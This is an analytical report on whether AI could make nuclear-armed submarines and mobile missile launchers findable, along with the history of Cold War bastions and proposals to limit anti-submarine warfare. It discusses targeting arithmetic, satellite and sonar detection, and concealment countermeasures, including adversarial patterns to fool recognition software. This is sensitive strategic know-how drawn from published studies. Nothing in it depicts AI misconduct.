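The Australian study considered broad areas of science rather than particular sensors, so nobody can check its forecast by calculating a detection range. But this approach is better suited to a long forecast, because a list of today's sensors will miss whatever scientists invent in the 2040s. The study also looks further ahead than Stefanick's forecast, which covers about 20 years. Submarines that navies are building now should still be in service in the 2050s, so a government could accept Stefanick's forecast and still worry about the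 Australian one.

Other forecasts put the change sooner. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. In this forecast, AI would combine signals from many sonar transmitters and receivers on ships, aircraft and drones. The Hoover Institution more cautiously says that drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s.

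The City St George's scenario avoids one weakness of passive sonar, because a quieter engine does not reduce an echo. Spreading the receivers out also helps, since they make no sound and are hard for a submarine to locate. Stefanick agrees that such networks will be among the most cost-effective sensors. But calculations for one type of active sonar in the Yellow Sea gave ranges of only about 3.5 to 5 kilometres, so a network would need a great many devices to cover an ocean. A navy could install and protect them much more easily near its own coast, where they would mostly detect foreign submarines.

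### How a submarine can cancel the gain

Under the sonar equation, if AI gives the searcher a 3-decibel advantage, making the submarine 3 decibels quieter restores the original detection range. Defense One (2020) reports that the new American Columbia class will use an electric motor in place of noisy mechanical gears. But Stefanick expects only small further improvements for boats that are already very quiet. Once a submarine is hard to distinguish from the sea around it, making it quieter brings little benefit.

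In the Chinese calculations for the Miyako Strait, the towed array could detect a fast submarine at up to 49 kilometres but a slow one at no more than 6. A missile submarine can usually go slowly with almost no disadvantage, because it does not have to chase anything and its missiles can fly thousands of kilometres.

A navy can also use decoys to appear to have more submarines than it does. The simplest decoy is a loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine. Such decoys are more convincing in shallow water, which removes some of the high-frequency detail that might reveal them. The Russian design bureau Rubin has advertised a large drone, the Surrogat-W, as able to imitate a submarine and travel more than 1,400 kilometres, but its description does not show that the drone works reliably.

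Every convincing decoy takes up the hunter's time, and jamming raises the noise level for everyone nearby. A jammer that raised the noise by 3 decibels would cancel the gain from AI, although the missile submarine would also find it harder to hear an approaching hunter.

Submarines in defended home waters, or bastions, have further protection because the defenders may find a hunting attack submarine before it finds its target. Stefanick treats this as two simultaneous searches. If the hunter finds its target at an average rate *a* and the defenders find the hunter at an average rate *d*, the chance that the defenders succeed first is *d*/(*a* + *d*). If the hunter needs 60 days on average and the defenders need 20, the defenders have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding first. If AI doubled the hunter's rate of search and left the defenders' unchanged, that chance would fall to 60 per cent.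 If it doubled both rates, the chance would stay at 75 per cent, but the first detection would come sooner on average.

A missile submarine that suspects someone is following it can also lead the follower past friendly sensors. The defenders then know roughly where the follower will be and don't have to search a whole sea. American intelligence analysts called this "delousing" during the Cold War.

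### Whose submarines, and where

NOSI's *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* (2019) summarizes an article by Owen Cote, an expert on undersea warfare. Cote argued that whether submarines can stay hidden depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where, and that geography partly decides the outcome.

| Missile submarines | How quiet they are | Where they patrol | What AI could change |
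|---|---|---|---|
| American | Probably the quietest in the world | Tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean | Very little, unless a rival can also cover vast areas |
| Russian | The newest may be close to American levels | About 3 million square kilometres, mostly near home | Faster searches for the hunter, but better warning for the defender |
| Chinese | Probably noisier, though improving | About 3 million square kilometres of coastal seas | Most in straits, outside bases and against older boats |

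American submarines are quiet, and they can sail directly into the Atlantic or Pacific, where they have plenty of room to hide. A network like Transparent Ocean would protect Chinese waters but would not cover most of the places where American submarines could hide. A rival would need to extend the network across oceans where it has few bases, and the United States would probably notice in time to respond.

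A Chinese submarine leaving the East China Sea for the open Pacific has to pass islands where Japan and the United States can use sensors to listen for it. If it stays in coastal seas, it avoids those sensors and gains the protection of Chinese ships and aircraft, but anyone hunting it has a smaller area to search.

The noise level of Chinese submarines remains uncertain. In 2009, American naval intelligence rated China's Type 094 missile submarine as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. An older Chinese source claimed the Type 094 was about as quiet as an American Los Angeles-class attack submarine. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the navy could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis had begun.

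Fanell therefore wanted the navy to follow every Chinese missile submarine that left on patrol, closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch. AI might help more with this than with a search of the open sea. The trailing crew would already know roughly where the target was, and software that could track a fainter signal would let them follow from farther away. With a 3-decibel gain in deep water, a submarine that had to stay within 5 kilometres of its target could stay within 7 instead. The gain would make the trailing submarine harder to detect and harder to shake off, but it would do little for a navy searching 3 million square kilometres.

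## What AI adds to the search for mobile launchers

A satellite several hundred kilometres up can photograph a missile launcher parked in the open, whereas a sonar may fail to hear a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away. Launchers are still hard to find because they move between photographs, their crews can hide them under cover, and they look much like other lorries from above. AI can help analysts sort the pictures and guess where a lost launcher has gone, but it can't shorten the wait for the next satellite pass.

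### Cameras, radar and intercepted signals

Satellite images have become much sharper and cheaper. French satellites of the late 1980s cost $200 million to build and showed details 10 metres across, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). The American company Planet's SkySat satellites cost less than $5 million and show details half a metre across. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) estimates from published pictures that China's DF-31 launcher is 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. A launcher that size would take up less than one pixel in the old French images and about 180 in a SkySat image.

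Revisit time is the time between one look at a place and the next. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a given place about six times a day, or once every four hours on average. The company plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day, or once every 48 minutes.

Cameras also need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and over land they have both about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. Satellite cameras could have seen all four at once in only 64 of the 8,760 hours of 2021. An attacker that relied on cameras would rarely be able to see even a large country's fixed bases all at once.

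Radar works at night and through cloud. A synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's movement to imitate a much larger antenna, which gives sharp images of stationary objects. Many radars can also switch to moving-target indication, which detects vehicles by the slight change their motion makes to the frequency of the echo. This shows a lorry as a moving dot, but not what kind of lorry it is. A searcher would use the sharp images to identify a parked launcher and the dots to follow it when it drove off.

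Satellites can also locate the source of a radio signal, which might reveal a launcher or command vehicle with a distinctive signal. Bracken's study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute adds drone video, mobile phones, security cameras and hacked computers to the list of sources. During the Cold War, by contrast, satellites passed only occasionally and agents seldom reported. Bracken doesn't expect a breakthrough from any single sensor, and thinks AI will be needed to direct so many sources and find a target in their data. He also expects fast progress, because most of the technology comes from commercial companies.

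### How far a launcher can get

The area where a launcher might be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 15 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour, it could be anywhere within 40 kilometres, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. The launcher can also keep moving while the attacker's missile is in the air. If its position is 15 minutes old when the attacker fires and the missile flies for 15 minutes, the position is half an hour old when the warhead arrives.

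A heavy launcher usually has to stay on roads, which shrinks the area it could be in. Li uses China's average road density at the time, 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre, and assumes that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys any launcher within 2.875 kilometres. Each warhead then covers 5.75 kilometres of road. The table applies his figures to a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Possible area | Road inside it | Warheads to cover the roads | Warheads to cover the whole area |
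|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 314 km² | 53 km | 9 | 19 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 210 km | 37 | 76 |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 km² | 850 km | 149 | 304 |

The last column applies where roads are very dense or the launcher can leave them. Terrain can also help the attacker. In a valley with a single road, a launcher could travel at most 10 kilometres in either direction in 15 minutes, so four warheads would cover every position it could reach.

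AI could save an attacker many warheads by narrowing the search. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might shrink the area to attack by orders of magnitude. Suppose software could predict from a unit's habits which tenth of the roads it was most likely to be on. After an hour, the attacker would need 15 warheads instead of 149. But if the prediction was right only 80 per cent of the time, about 26 of China's 132 intercontinental launchers would be somewhere else.

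An attacker could in theory avoid the problem by sending missiles an updated target position in flight. Fetter and Sankaran write that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy could interfere with them or even divert a warhead. U.S. ballistic-missile warheads also can't steer once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. Conventional weapons would need even better information, since they have to land almost exactly on the target.

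### More launchers change the arithmetic

Li's own calculation assumes that the attacker has perfect knowledge at the moment of launch. American submarines fire from 4,000 kilometres away at 20 Chinese launchers that are already moving, and the missiles arrive 14 minutes later. The attacker would need two to four warheads for each launcher travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, 8 to 16 at 40 kilometres an hour, and 40 to 80 at 90 kilometres an hour, a speed that would be technically challenging for such a vehicle.

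Even the highest figure comes to 1,600 warheads for all 20 launchers, slightly fewer than the United States then had of a single type on its submarines. Li concluded that China could not protect its missiles by movement alone and would also have to hide them.

China now has more than six times as many launchers as he assumed. If they could move at 40 kilometres an hour, destroying them would take about 1,050 to 2,100 warheads. The United States had about 1,750 deployed in 2019 (Kallenborn 2019, *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*), and it would want some of those for China's silos and for Russia. At only 20 kilometres an hour, about 260 to 530 warheads would be enough. A disarming strike would therefore take many more warheads than it would have against the smaller force, but China's larger force has not made one impossible for an attacker that knows where every launcher is.

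### Whether radar could follow them all

The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on costs, studied radar satellites for this purpose in 2007. Fetter and Sankaran report that its most capable design used 21 satellites and would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40 per cent of the time, with an average wait of about seven minutes. On the most optimistic assumptions, it could have tracked fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Imaging an area at one-metre resolution 75 per cent of the time would have required 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

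Li examined a similar network of 21 satellites and found many ways for launchers to avoid detection. The radar can't detect moving vehicles that are almost directly below the satellite. When the satellite is low in the sky, buildings, hills and trees block the radar. Li calculated that a three-storey building 3 metres from a launcher hides it whenever the satellite is less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar could then detect the launcher for less than a quarter of each pass, and would detect almost nothing on a road lined with trees.

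Moving-target radar also detects only movement towards or away from the satellite. A launcher driving across the radar's line of sight at 20 kilometres an hour would disappear from the radar for 36 to 100 seconds, long enough to travel 200 to 560 metres. If this happened at a busy junction, the radar would show several dots afterwards, and the searcher would have to work out which one was the launcher.

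Software could help to follow a launcher by comparing each vehicle's speed and route with data on how launchers move, but its mistakes would accumulate. If it picked the right vehicle 99 times out of 100, and had to pick once every 15 minutes, there would be only a 38 per cent chance that it was still following the launcher after 24 hours on the road.

China could also make its launchers harder for radar to see. Li proposes a box with flat, slightly tilted sides that would reflect most of the radar's energy away from the satellite. If the box cut the launcher's apparent size on radar from 10 square metres to 2, the searcher would need 50 satellites instead of 21 for the same coverage. The searcher would need 200 satellites at 0.2 square metres and 2,139 at 0.01 square metres, which Li treats as the theoretical limit.

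Later research by Thomas MacDonald, now at Lawrence Livermore, supports Li's doubts. *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 doctoral thesis, simulated networks of radar satellites and nuclear attacks based on the positions they supplied. He found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat it. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) extended the analysis to several kinds of sensor working together. MacDonald argues that other scholars greatly underestimate how hard the task is because they assume crews will operate their launchers badly.

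His cost estimate may become outdated sooner than his conclusions about countermeasures. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that small radars like these scan the ground about a hundredth as fast as the ones in the 2007 study. About 2,100 of them would therefore match the scanning rate of the study's 21 large satellites, for roughly $10 billion to $21 billion before launch and running costs. They might still miss a slow or disguised lorry, but the cost of satellites alone may not protect launchers for much longer.

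The United States has tried to build such a system before. In 2000 Congress ended a programme for 24 radar satellites, and its successor never reached orbit. The US Space Development Agency has since begun building networks of many small military satellites, but the radar satellites that Pimpale expects from 2028 are not yet in orbit.

Fetter and Sankaran report that China also launched more than 400 satellites in about two years as part of an effort to use them for military surveillance and targeting. The United States has no mobile launchers, so the satellites threaten its ships instead, but they could also watch Russian or Indian launchers.

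The search is easier in a small country. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that better sensors are eroding concealment around the world, though states with considerable resources can keep their forces survivable at high cost. North Korea, whose roads they modelled, is poor and has about an eightieth of China's area. Satellites have far less ground to cover there, and aircraft can observe it from South Korea and from over the sea. Bracken thinks North Korea has been slow to appreciate how seriously improved tracking threatens its missiles. Even so, after an hour unobserved, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area equal to about 4 per cent of the country.

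### Teaching software to recognize a launcher

Early arguments about AI and launchers were largely about training data. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published a study of how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. In 2019 Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued that AI would not threaten deterrence, partly because there were too few pictures of nuclear launchers to train software to tell them from commercial lorries.

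Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and unconventional weapons, replied that outsiders could not know how many pictures governments had collected in secret. He added that people could check what the software found, and that analysts who knew a rival's habits could direct it to likely locations. He agreed that AI was unlikely to endanger hidden forces from day to day, but thought it might occasionally create a chance to attack them.

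The shortage of launcher pictures matters less now. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, learned from 1.28 million labelled images. Developers today can take a model already trained on a vast number of ordinary pictures and adapt it with far fewer examples. They can also generate artificial views of a launcher from a three-dimensional model. Winter-Levy points out that China parades many of its launchers through Beijing, so pictures of them are easy to find.

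But parades don't show what a launcher will look like in a war. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to recognize a missile from images taken at an angle. When the test images showed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right only about 25 per cent of the time, but it reported a success rate of 90 per cent. An attacker who believed the higher figure could badly misjudge how many launchers would survive.

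False alarms are as much of a problem on land as at sea. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that if the software mistook one vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher, it could flag about 100 wrong vehicles for every real launcher, or 13,200 false alarms for 132 launchers. If an analyst needed one minute to check each, 100 analysts would take more than two hours, and the launchers could have driven far away by then.

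A second sensor could remove most of the false alarms. If it also wrongly flagged one vehicle in 10,000, and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, only one or two of the 13,200 would remain. But if each sensor recognized 95 per cent of real launchers, the two together would confirm only about 90 per cent. A good decoy could also fool both sensors.

A rival can attack the software directly. Small changes to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make a recognition program mistake one object for another, and researchers have fooled such programs with altered road signs. The rival wouldn't need a copy of the American program, because a pattern that fools one program often fools others. It could train its own program, find a pattern that fools it and paint that pattern on its launchers. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against this kind of attack,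 though nobody has found an attack that always works. Horowitz and colleagues add that a rival could tamper with the data used to train a program.

Fetter and Sankaran think these weaknesses favour a capable defender for now, and that Russia or China could help North Korea exploit them.

### What happened in past hunts

In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's truck-mounted Scud missiles. They controlled the air and much of the search area was open desert, but nobody could later confirm that they had destroyed any mobile launchers. Firing a missile gave away the launcher's position, but the crew could drive off before an aircraft arrived.

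The same war showed that software can fail against an unexpected target. Some Scuds broke up in flight, and the debris confused the American Patriot system meant to shoot them down. Engineers had to make 11 changes to the software before it worked against the Scuds. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a nuclear attack would leave no time for such corrections.

Sensors have improved greatly since then. A study published by Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, describes major technical advances in attacking mobile missiles but says the organizations involved need to coordinate better. From 2017, the American programme Project Maven used AI to find targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. Drones could not fly as freely over China or Russia, which have strong air defences.

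Israel had more success against Iran in June 2025. It controlled the air over much of Iran, and its military said it had disabled about half of Iran's launchers in 12 days. Iran was still firing missiles on the last day. By Israel's own count, the campaign did well at limiting damage but fell far short of disarming Iran. Israel could also strike repeatedly over many days, whereas a state trying to disarm a nuclear power would have only minutes or hours.

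### How crews can stay hidden

A defender can easily move its launchers at times when they are hard to spot. Li advises China to move a few launchers occasionally in peacetime, when crews can wait for cloud and choose a sheltered road. Crews can also leave the warheads in storage, which reduces the risk of an accident, and these movements are less likely to cause alarm than a sudden dispersal in a crisis. Lalwani likewise describes launchers moving in short bursts at night or under cloud.

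Netting over a road hides launchers from cameras. It can also block radar if it is metal and its gaps are much smaller than the radar's wavelength, which is typically a few centimetres. Tunnels hide launchers from both, but a searcher that sees a launcher drive in can watch the exits. The defender might then send out the launcher with four decoys. At nine warheads per vehicle after 15 minutes, the attacker would need 45 warheads for all five vehicles instead of 9 for the launcher alone.

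A launcher can also be disguised as an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose vehicle looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry from the outside and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran write that no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite images. For radio signals, they suggest adding hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one. AI could make the decoys' false messages more convincing.

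Radar detects fast vehicles more easily than slow ones, so crews would do better to drive slowly while hiding from radar and as fast as they can once missiles are on the way.

A defender could also attack the satellites. This would work best against a small network, where each loss leaves a gap during which crews could move their launchers. With thousands of satellites, the defender would have to destroy many of them, and the searcher could launch replacements. Jamming might be more practical. The Republic of Agora (2025), reproducing a CSIS assessment of threats in space, includes attacks on radar satellites in its category of electronic weapons, whose effects last only while the weapon is operating. That may be long enough to move a launcher. Lalwani expects attacks on satellites to be less likely in peacetime than in a conflict because they would be so provocative.

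### Why the result differs from the case at sea

AI could improve the search for mobile launchers more than the search for submarines. Submarines are hard to find mainly because sound fades in water, which software can't change. Gaps in satellite coverage are partly a matter of money, and a state can fill some of them with cheaper satellites. It can then search all the images again as its software improves.

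Defenders on land, however, have more ways to respond. They control the roads and can add nets, tunnels and decoys where needed. A searcher's satellites carry no weapons, so even after a perfect sighting, the launcher can move while a missile is on its way. An attack submarine trailing a missile submarine, by contrast, can fire a torpedo within minutes.

Missing a Chinese submarine would also be worse for an attacker than missing a Chinese launcher, because a Type 094 submarine carries 12 missiles and each launcher carries one.

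A pledge covering launchers would mainly protect states that can't afford good countermeasures or don't use them. It could also remove a reason for China to take the risk of keeping nuclear warheads on its launchers in peacetime. Li warned in 2007 that Chinese leaders might feel forced to do this if they believed American claims of being able to track the launchers continuously, even if the claims were exaggerated.

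## Submarine bastions and the Cold War attempts to limit the hunt

No nuclear-armed state appears ever to have signed an agreement limiting the hunt for another state's ballistic-missile submarines. Soviet leaders asked for limits in the 1970s and 1980s, and some American scientists also proposed them, but the United States and Britain refused. The closest thing to a pledge was a policy statement that the Carter administration put in a report to Congress and the Reagan administration dropped. The Soviet Union instead protected its submarines with longer-range missiles, quieter boats and defended waters close to home.

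### How Soviet submarines retreated to the bastions

The first modern Soviet missile submarines, the Yankee class, entered service in 1968. Their missiles could not reach the United States from Soviet waters, so the crews had to cross an ocean. A boat from the northern bases travelled more than 2,400 kilometres just to reach the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

In early exercises with its own nuclear submarines, the US Navy discovered that their reactors and steam machinery made a continuous noise that sonar could pick up from far away. It then laid a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS off the American coast and at chokepoints, according to *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, an essay from CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, American forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments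 and stood ready to attack them.

According to *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), a blog post that appears to quote a popular history of submarine spying, American submarines were in position to fire on nearly every Soviet Yankee-class submarine that came within range of the United States. Mendenhall (2018) writes in *Fluid Foundations* that the United States already held a "tremendous acoustic advantage" when the Yankees appeared.

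Austin Long and Brendan Green, who defended damage limitation against Glaser and Fetter, argue in their 2015 article *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence had important successes against both submarines and mobile missiles. They conclude that most analysts have overrated the safety of second-strike forces.

This record shows that the US Navy could follow the boats that went to sea, but not that it could have sunk the whole force. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had 62 missile submarines and normally kept 15 to 25 per cent of them at sea, or about 9 to 16 boats. With a few days' warning it could have sent out more than half. Following a dozen noisy submarines in peacetime was much easier than finding 30 or more in a crisis.

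The American advantage also depended on conditions that the Soviet Union could change. The blog post lists three: Soviet boats had to stay noisy, their commanders had to remain unaware of how often they were followed, and the boats had to keep patrolling in the open sea. By the end of the 1970s, all three were failing.

Soviet patrols changed after 1972, when the navy deployed the SS-N-8, a missile that could reach North America from waters near the Soviet coast. *Withholding & Attacking SSBNs* (Tritten, 1988) describes how newer Soviet submarines then stayed in bastions close to home. The main ones were in the Barents Sea in the north and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. American, British and French submarines continued to rely on stealth in the open ocean.

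The Soviet Union also learned how exposed its submarines had been. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, ran a spy ring with his son, his brother and a friend, Jerry Whitworth, until the FBI arrested them in May 1985. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) calls it the biggest espionage leak in the navy's history. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ring enabled the Soviet Union to decipher "secure" naval messages. CSBA says the ring showed Moscow how easy Soviet submarines were to hear, and dates the erosion of the American lead in quieting to the mid-1970s.

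Walker probably did more to make Soviet submarines quieter than to send them into the bastions. The SS-N-8 entered service in 1972, so Soviet engineers had probably begun designing it before his information could have had much effect. But the case shows that a state can lose an advantage in searching even when nothing is wrong with its sensors, because one well-placed spy may be enough to tell the other side that it needs to adapt.

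The United States also prepared for a breakthrough in submarine detection that never came. Mendenhall writes that American officials seriously feared one in the 1960s, although Soviet efforts had little success. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned a study that compared 124 ideas for missile forces that could survive an attack. Only two were for forces based at sea, but one of these became the Trident missile system. Its longer range gave American submarines more ocean to hide in.

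### The plan to attack the bastions

In the 1980s the US Navy announced that it would enter the bastions in a war. This was part of its Maritime Strategy for fighting the Soviet Union at sea, which Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, set out in January 1986. American submarines and patrol aircraft would first move forward and force Soviet submarines to retreat into defensive positions. They would then attack "all Soviet submarines, including ballistic missile submarines", and continue until they had destroyed the Soviet fleets. All of this would happen before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

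The US Navy had two reasons for planning to hunt Soviet missile submarines. The first was to keep Soviet attack submarines busy guarding them, so that the attack submarines could not sink the ships carrying troops and supplies to Europe. The second was to help end the war. Watkins argued that each missile submarine sunk would shift the nuclear balance towards the United States, making both nuclear escalation and a longer war less attractive to Moscow.

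Stefanick was already sceptical of such searches at the time. His article in the Federation of American Scientists' *Attacking the Soviet Sea Based Deterrent* (1986), drawn from a book published in 1987, estimated how long 20 American attack submarines would need to search the shallow Arctic shelf north of the Soviet Union, about 2.7 million square kilometres. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given boat, they would need nine weeks in poor listening conditions and about two days in very good ones. He expected the search to take about a month because conditions would vary.

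Even that estimate favored the searchers, because he assumed that they moved at 20 knots, when such searches usually proceed at less than 10, and that the Soviet side did nothing to stop them. In practice the searchers would face mines, decoys and diesel-electric submarines, which are very quiet on battery power. If an American boat sank under the ice, its headquarters might not know for days.

The plan also needed an early start. American submarines from the east coast would take at least five days to reach Soviet waters, and by then Soviet missile submarines could have left port. The navy therefore wanted to send its submarines during a crisis, possibly before any fighting. A president trying to calm the crisis would then have 20 to 30 attack submarines heading into the most sensitive Soviet waters and would have difficulty communicating with them. If the president ordered them home, Soviet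 leaders might not believe they had left.

Some evidence suggests that the threat tied down Soviet forces. CSBA writes that American operations near the bastions led the Soviet navy to keep its best attack submarines there. But the Soviet navy might have done much of this anyway. The Federation of American Scientists article notes that 40 per cent of Soviet investment in warships between 1957 and 1975 went into missile submarines, and that Soviet policy seemed to rank defending them above attacking Western shipping.

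If Russia or China keeps attack submarines at home because it fears a hunt for its missile submarines, a believable modern pledge to leave the missile submarines alone could free some attack submarines to threaten American ships. The pledge would add little to that threat if the country kept its attack submarines at home anyway, because it doubted the pledge or wanted to guard against other enemies.

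### Whether the hunt would have led to nuclear war

Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known warning against such operations. He argued from 1982 that a conventional war could cause what he called inadvertent escalation by destroying part of the Soviet nuclear force, even if nobody intended to start a nuclear war. Soviet leaders would not know whether their submarine losses were a by-product of the fighting or preparation for a first strike, and they might use nuclear weapons out of fear.

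Stefanick worried more about the use of nuclear weapons at sea than about a nuclear attack on American cities, which he thought unlikely because it would bring a similar attack on Soviet cities. Torpedoes have trouble following targets in shallow water, so a Soviet commander who had briefly detected an American submarine might want to use a nuclear depth charge. The explosion would be far from any city, and Moscow might not see it as a major escalation. The American president would then have to decide how to respond to the first use of a nuclear weapon since 1945.

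He also found a contradiction in the navy's reasoning. The navy assumed that Soviet leaders cared enough about their missile submarines to end a war to save them, but not enough to use a nuclear weapon to protect them.

The navy's defenders replied that the losses would come too slowly to cause panic. Brooks, an American ambassador and former submarine commander, argued in 1993 that submarines, unlike missiles in silos, would be lost one at a time over days or weeks. No single loss would be important enough to justify a nuclear strike, and Moscow would have plenty of time to consider other responses.

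Tritten added that Soviet planners intended to do the same to the West. They openly described sinking Western missile submarines as a main task of their navy, and he found no sign in their writings that they expected nuclear retaliation for it. Citing Stefanick's 1987 book, he also thought the West could never sink enough boats to eliminate the Soviet nuclear reserve.

Brooks is right that a submarine campaign differs from an attack on silos. But suppose American submarines sank 15 missile submarines in a month, or one every two days. Soviet leaders would not have to decide how to respond after the first loss, but after two weeks they could see that the losses were continuing. If they feared losing the rest of their missile submarines, they would have a reason to act while they still had most of them.

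Soviet leaders might not know how many submarines they had lost. Missile submarines are safest when they send no messages, and a buoy that signals a sinking would probably fail under ice. Soviet leaders might therefore underestimate their losses and feel little of the pressure that Watkins was counting on. They might also imagine losses that had not happened, so even an unsuccessful hunt could cause the fear that worried Posen.

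Tritten, who favoured attacking the submarines, accepted that states may react more strongly to attacks near their own shores. Submarines could hide behind the narrow entrance to the White Sea, which the Soviet Union claimed as internal waters, with the same legal status as land. Soviet lawyers had also called the Sea of Okhotsk a "closed sea".

The two superpowers never fought the war that would have tested these arguments. American submarines operated near the bastions in the 1980s without causing a nuclear crisis, but those peacetime operations don't show what would have happened once the submarines began to fire.

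### The promise that Washington made and dropped

The United States briefly disavowed hunting Soviet missile submarines. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) traced what American officials had said on the subject over the previous 15 years. The Carter administration's arms control statement for fiscal year 1980 declared a policy "of not developing an anti-SSBN capability", meaning an ability to attack missile submarines.

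The wording soon weakened. The statement for 1981 repeated the policy but rejected only "a disarming first strike" against Soviet nuclear forces, including submarines. That would have left the navy free to sink the submarines gradually in a conventional war. The Reagan administration kept the line about a first strike in the statement for 1982, but its statement for 1983 left out any denial that the navy would hunt missile submarines.

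Other officials undermined the promise while it was in force. In 1979 Admiral Thomas Hayward said the Soviet Union must understand that in war there would be "no sanctuaries for their forces". In 1980 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States had developed technology that could put some Soviet submarine missiles at risk if the navy deployed enough of it. Meanwhile the navy kept buying equipment that could find submarines of every type.

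Perse concluded that Soviet leaders had good reason to expect attacks on their missile submarines long before Watkins announced them. He doubted that the Carter-era statements had reassured anyone. He inferred Soviet views from American statements alone, but the inference is reasonable because Soviet forces were preparing throughout this period to defend the bastions.

Carter's policy is a poor test of whether a pledge can work. It appeared in a technical report, lasted only a few years and required nothing in return, and the navy's own leaders were contradicting it. Zhao's proposed promise to China would address this last weakness by having political leaders give the military clear orders.

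### Sanctuaries, trailing bans and smaller fleets

Formal proposals for limits began in the early 1970s. *SSBN Survivability* (Hayes 1982), a thesis by an American naval officer, examined whether five of them might belong in the strategic arms talks then under way.

The most ambitious proposal came from Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM. In 1972 he suggested setting aside areas of ocean that one side's missile submarines could patrol and the other side's anti-submarine forces could not enter. Each area had to be large compared with the range of the hunters' sensors and weapons, without obstructing merchant shipping or other naval traffic. In a conventional war, missile submarines would have safe passage to their sanctuary. They could travel on the surface or tow a buoy that identified them.

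Garwin believed American submarines were safe enough without an agreement. He wanted to calm "exaggerated fears" of a sudden breakthrough in detection. His argument resembled the modern case for a pledge.

Hayes also proposed a ban on trailing missile submarines with active sonar. A submarine's crew can usually detect a vessel that is following closely and sending out sonar pulses, so violations would be obvious. The US Navy preferred to follow silently with passive sonar, which the ban would have allowed, so Hayes thought the United States would give up little. But he expected the navy to refuse for fear that limits on passive tracking would come next.

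Others wanted to cut the number of attack submarines until neither side had enough to follow all of the other's missile submarines. Brian McCue, whose proposals Hayes discusses, suggested that each side should have half as many nuclear attack submarines as its rival had missile submarines. The Soviet Union had 62 missile submarines, so the United States could have kept 31 of its 79 nuclear attack submarines. McCue had calculated that silently trailing the whole Soviet force would take about 455 attack submarines, so a much looser limit would also have prevented it. But the navy wanted its attack submarines for conventional war, and the two sides would have argued about whether to count Soviet submarines that carried cruise missiles.

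Another proposal was a ban on testing missile warheads designed to plunge into the sea and explode at depth. A large nuclear explosion, unlike a torpedo, does not have to be close to a submarine to destroy it. Hayes cites Roger Speed's calculation for a Soviet attack on 17 American submarines, each located to within about 28 kilometres. If the warheads arrived an hour after the submarines were located, about 150 one-megaton warheads could cover everywhere the submarines might be. If the Soviet Union also had to attack 83 false contacts, it would need about 800.

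By that calculation, AI software that reduced false contacts from 83 to zero could save an attacker about 650 warheads without detecting any more submarines. The attacker would still have to locate every submarine at about the same time, which the Soviet Union could not do.

| Proposal | What it would have limited | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctuaries | Anti-submarine forces in agreed areas | Loss of access to important waters; effects on allies |
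| Ban on active trailing | Following missile submarines with sonar pulses | Silent trailing would continue |
| Cap on attack submarines | The number available for trailing | Their role in conventional war; which boats to count |
| Ban on testing plunging warheads | Missile attacks on roughly located submarines | Secret tests, or deployment without tests |
| Ban on large fixed active sonars | Equipment for finding submarines over wide areas | The same equipment could help to protect home waters |

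### Soviet offers and Western refusals

Moscow first raised limits on anti-submarine warfare as a counter-demand during the SALT II arms talks. In September 1978, American negotiators proposed banning tests of submarine-launched missiles on low, fast paths suited to surprise attack. Soviet negotiators said they might agree if the deal addressed surprise attack as a whole, including through severe limits on anti-submarine warfare.

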